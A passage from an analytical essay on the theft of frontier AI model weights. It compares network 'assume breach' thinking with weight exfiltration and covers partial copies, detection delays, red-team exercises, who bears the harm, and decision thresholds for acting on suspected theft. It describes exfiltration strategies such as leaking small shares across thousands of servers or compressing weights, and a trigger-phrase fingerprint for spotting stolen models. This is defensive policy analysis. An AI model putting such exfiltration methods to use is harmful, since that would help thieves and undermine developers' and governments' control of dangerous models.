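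A thief may also use the stolen model to build better ones. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up research at the company. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress. If so, a developer with such a model makes a year of ordinary progress in six months, twice as much as a rival without one. A rival that stole the model could match the developer's pace if it had enough chips. The estimate of a doubling is shaky because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

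The ageing of models is therefore some comfort to a developer worried about competitors, but very little to a government worried about weapons.

### Whether a thief can get away with only part of a model

If a spy would otherwise read someone's mail for two weeks, a defender who evicts the spy after one week protects the second week's mail. A model's weights are a single set of files, so evicting a thief who has finished copying them is too late to protect any of them.

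But a thief who doesn't finish copying the weights may have almost nothing, which helps a defender who notices in time. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole, and they count a theft as failed if the developer detects it midway.

Suppose a thief copies data at a steady rate, and security staff are equally likely to step in at any moment between the start and twice the time the copying takes. Half the time they are too late. The other half, they stop the thief halfway on average. If the data are customer records worth $100 million, the expected loss is

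½ × 100 + ½ × 50 = $75 million

If the data are a model worth $100 million, and an incomplete copy is worthless, the expected loss is

½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = $50 million

(The figures are invented.) The same security staff therefore prevent twice as much loss when they are guarding a model.

An experiment by Brown and colleagues suggests that large gaps in a model's weights would be hard to fill, though they did not directly test whether part of a model is worthless. They retrained a set of random weights in the same way as their compressed models, and the result did no better than guessing. Compression is less damaging than a gap because it keeps a rough version of every part.

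How much the defender gains depends on the speed of the theft. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, the paper behind the inference checks described earlier, distinguish three cases:

- **Fast:** 10,000 servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights, and the theft is over before anyone can intervene.
- **Intermediate:** the theft takes days or weeks, so security staff have time to respond.
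- **Slow:** the theft takes months or years, and the model may no longer be worth having when the copy is complete.

At METR's rate of progress, if a thief takes 200 days to steal a model's weights, frontier models will be 3.5 times as capable as the stolen model by the time the theft is complete. If the thief compresses the weights and finishes in 12.5 days, frontier models will be only about 8% more capable.

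After interrupting a theft, the developer also has to keep the thief out. A thief who left with 90% of a model needs only the remaining 10% when they break in again, unless the developer has replaced the model by then. The developer should therefore consider retiring the model early.

### Whether anyone finds out

Spies who want a steady supply of information have to keep coming back, and each visit gives the defender another chance to notice them. Even the SolarWinds intrusion came to light, after about 14 months of undetected access by Nevo's count, which starts in 2019. Investigators learned which networks the intruders had entered, but Nevo says the public still doesn't fully know what they took.

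A thief who has the weights doesn't need to come back, and can run the model abroad in secret.

A thief who offers the model to the public is much easier to catch. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to react in a distinctive way to a secret phrase. If a suspicious new service appeared, the developer could enter the phrase and check for that reaction. Unlike the watermark that Brown and colleagues tested, this check doesn't require access to the weights. But Banerjee thinks a state is unlikely to offer a stolen model to the public, because it would harm its diplomatic relations if the theft became known.

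States also discover thefts by spying on one another. A friendly intelligence service told the United States about the Soviet transmitters in its typewriters, but the warning came about eight years after the operation began. Even a one-year delay would be too long for a model whose lead in hacking lasts less than a year.

A plan for stolen weights therefore can't depend on detecting the theft. A company can keep an incident-response team on call and send it in when something looks wrong, but a government worried about secret theft has to pay for its defences without knowing whether anyone has stolen the weights.

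### Whether defenders get enough practice

Security teams learn from their own intrusions and from other organizations'. Mandiant investigates enough cases each year to publish median dwell times, and companies that have never been breached can use its findings.

AI developers can use much of this experience, but some of their equipment is unusual. Nevo called machine-learning infrastructure "shockingly insecure" compared with other software, and said that the chips' built-in code usually goes unaudited. Few other industries have found and fixed these weaknesses.

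Organizations have even less practice at surviving the theft of weights. If a rival steals the first model that can do AI research by itself, the victim may learn a great deal from the theft but never get a chance to apply those lessons.

Exercises can make up for some of this. Suppose a defence has a chance p of failing in each attack, and the attacks are independent. The chance that it survives n attacks in a row is

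(1 − p)ⁿ

If each attack has a 10% chance of succeeding, the chance of stopping all of them falls below 5% at 29 attacks. A developer that survives 29 realistic exercises therefore has good evidence that its defence fails less than 10% of the time. It would need to survive 299 to have equally good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. With one exercise every quarter, as Nevo has proposed for important AI systems, 29 would take more than seven years, and the developer would have changed its systems many times by then. The red team would also have to be as good as a top-tier state attacker.

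Exercises are worthwhile just for the particular weaknesses they find, although they are much less good at proving that a defence is sound. A developer can also rehearse the first days after a theft, when it has to decide whom to warn and which credentials to replace, but not what a rival would do with the model over the following year.

The thief may not get much practice either. Banerjee suggests that attackers might have only "one chance", because developers would tighten their security after a theft, but also thinks attackers could well have many chances. Developers would tighten their security only if they noticed the theft.

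The claim that a single theft is decisive also conflicts with the claim that stolen models quickly lose their value. If a stolen model is obsolete within months, the developer can learn from the loss and protect the next one better. One theft is decisive only if the model causes lasting harm or helps the thief build a better one before it becomes obsolete.

### Who bears the harm

When the engineering firm loses its drawings, the firm itself bears the harm, and it can change its own network to prevent another loss. Most of the harm from stolen weights would fall on people who have no say in the developer's security. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026) reports that the open letter of August 2026 on AI-enabled attacks warned that hospitals, technology firms and other companies could soon be at risk. A criminal with stolen weights would probably attack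 the same kinds of victim.

Let H be the total harm from a theft, s the share of it that the developer bears, and Δ the amount by which a security measure lowers the chance of theft. The measure is worth its cost C to the country if

C < Δ × H

but worth it to the developer only if

C < Δ × s × H

In an earlier example, $400 million of extra security cut the chance of a $20 billion loss from 20% to 15%. This reduces the country's expected loss by $1 billion, well above the cost. A developer that bears a tenth of the harm reduces its own expected loss by only $100 million, so it should refuse to pay.

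Any delay that better security causes also falls on the developer. RAND warned in 2024 that securing rapidly improving models adequately would take investment "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be". The reviews Faisal describes suggest that RAND was right.

Developers could lose a lot from a theft, including customers, government contracts and some of their lead over competitors. But if Banerjee is right that a thief couldn't profitably sell access to the model, the developer would lose fewer sales, and others would bear a larger share of the harm.

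This problem also exists on networks, though usually in a milder form. Storm-0558 exploited Microsoft's lapses to read the mail of Microsoft's customers. Governments can set rules for AI developers, as Neuberger wants, or make developers legally liable for some of the harm that thieves do with their models. Liability would work poorly for thefts that nobody detects, so rules that apply before a theft are probably more useful.

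Even a developer that paid for all the harm couldn't prevent much of it after a theft, because it can't update the computers of a potential victim such as a hospital. The hospital also has no way to guard the weights.

### What it costs to be wrong

A company that wrongly assumes an intruder is on its network wastes some money and annoys some of its staff. A government that wrongly believes a rival already has its best model could make much worse mistakes. It might tell its own developers to skip safety tests to stay ahead, or sabotage the rival's data centres before the rival can use the model.

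As with the decision to warn people of a suspected theft, the answer depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If an action would bring a net gain of G when the assumption is true and do damage D when it is false, the action makes sense once the chance that the assumption is true is above D/(G + D). The examples in the table are invented, and the software figures come from the earlier example of planning for theft.

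| Action | Damage if the assumption is false | Net gain if it is true | Makes sense if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search a company's network for an intruder | $50,000 | $2 million | 2% |
| Fix flaws in widely used software early | $400 million | $4.6 billion | 8% |
| Skip safety tests to stay ahead of a rival | $30 billion | $10 billion | 75% |
| Sabotage a rival's data centres | $180 billion | $20 billion | 90% |

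A government that puts the chance of theft at 50% should fix the software, but it should not skip the tests or attack anyone. If it treated the theft as a fact, as the doctrine says to, it would overlook this difference. Assuming theft is therefore reasonable when choosing defences but dangerous when choosing attacks.

A false belief about theft is also hard to correct. A company that searches its network thoroughly and finds nothing can relax a little, but a rival state can't easily prove that it has no secret copy of a model. If the belief starts a race, the rival may respond by speeding up its own work, and both countries would then take the risks of a race over a theft that never happened.

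Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" in AI policy generally. Governments that act too early may get stuck with measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. For stolen weights, a government can avoid much of the dilemma by starting with measures that are useful anyway, such as fixing software.

A developer that assumes its weights will be stolen may also use that as an excuse for weak security, seeing no point in paying to delay the theft. But a delay gives defenders time to prepare, and keeping out most thieves is worthwhile even if one state gets in.

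### How the premises apply to each assumption

The comparison with networks is strongest for the intrusion assumption, which is that an attacker is inside the developer's systems but has not yet taken a usable copy of the weights. It is weaker for a developer that expects to lose its weights eventually, and weaker still for a government that believes a rival already has them.

| Premise | Intrusion assumption | Eventual-theft assumption | Past-theft assumption |
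|---|---|---|---|
| Harm stops on eviction | Holds | Fails once the copy is complete | Fails, though the model's lead over others shrinks |
| Losses come in parts | Holds, and an interrupted thief may get almost nothing | Holds only until the copy is complete | Fails for that model |
| Intrusions come to light | Mostly holds, but slowly for spies | Holds for thieves who sell or publish the model, mostly fails for states | Mostly fails if a state runs the model in secret |
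| Defenders learn by repetition | Holds, with help from exercises | Holds in part, through exercises and thefts of less important models | Fails for that model, but the lessons may protect the next |
| The victim bears the loss and can act | Holds in part: the developer can act but would bear only some of the loss | Mostly fails without rules or liability | Mostly fails, because others bear the harm and have to respond |
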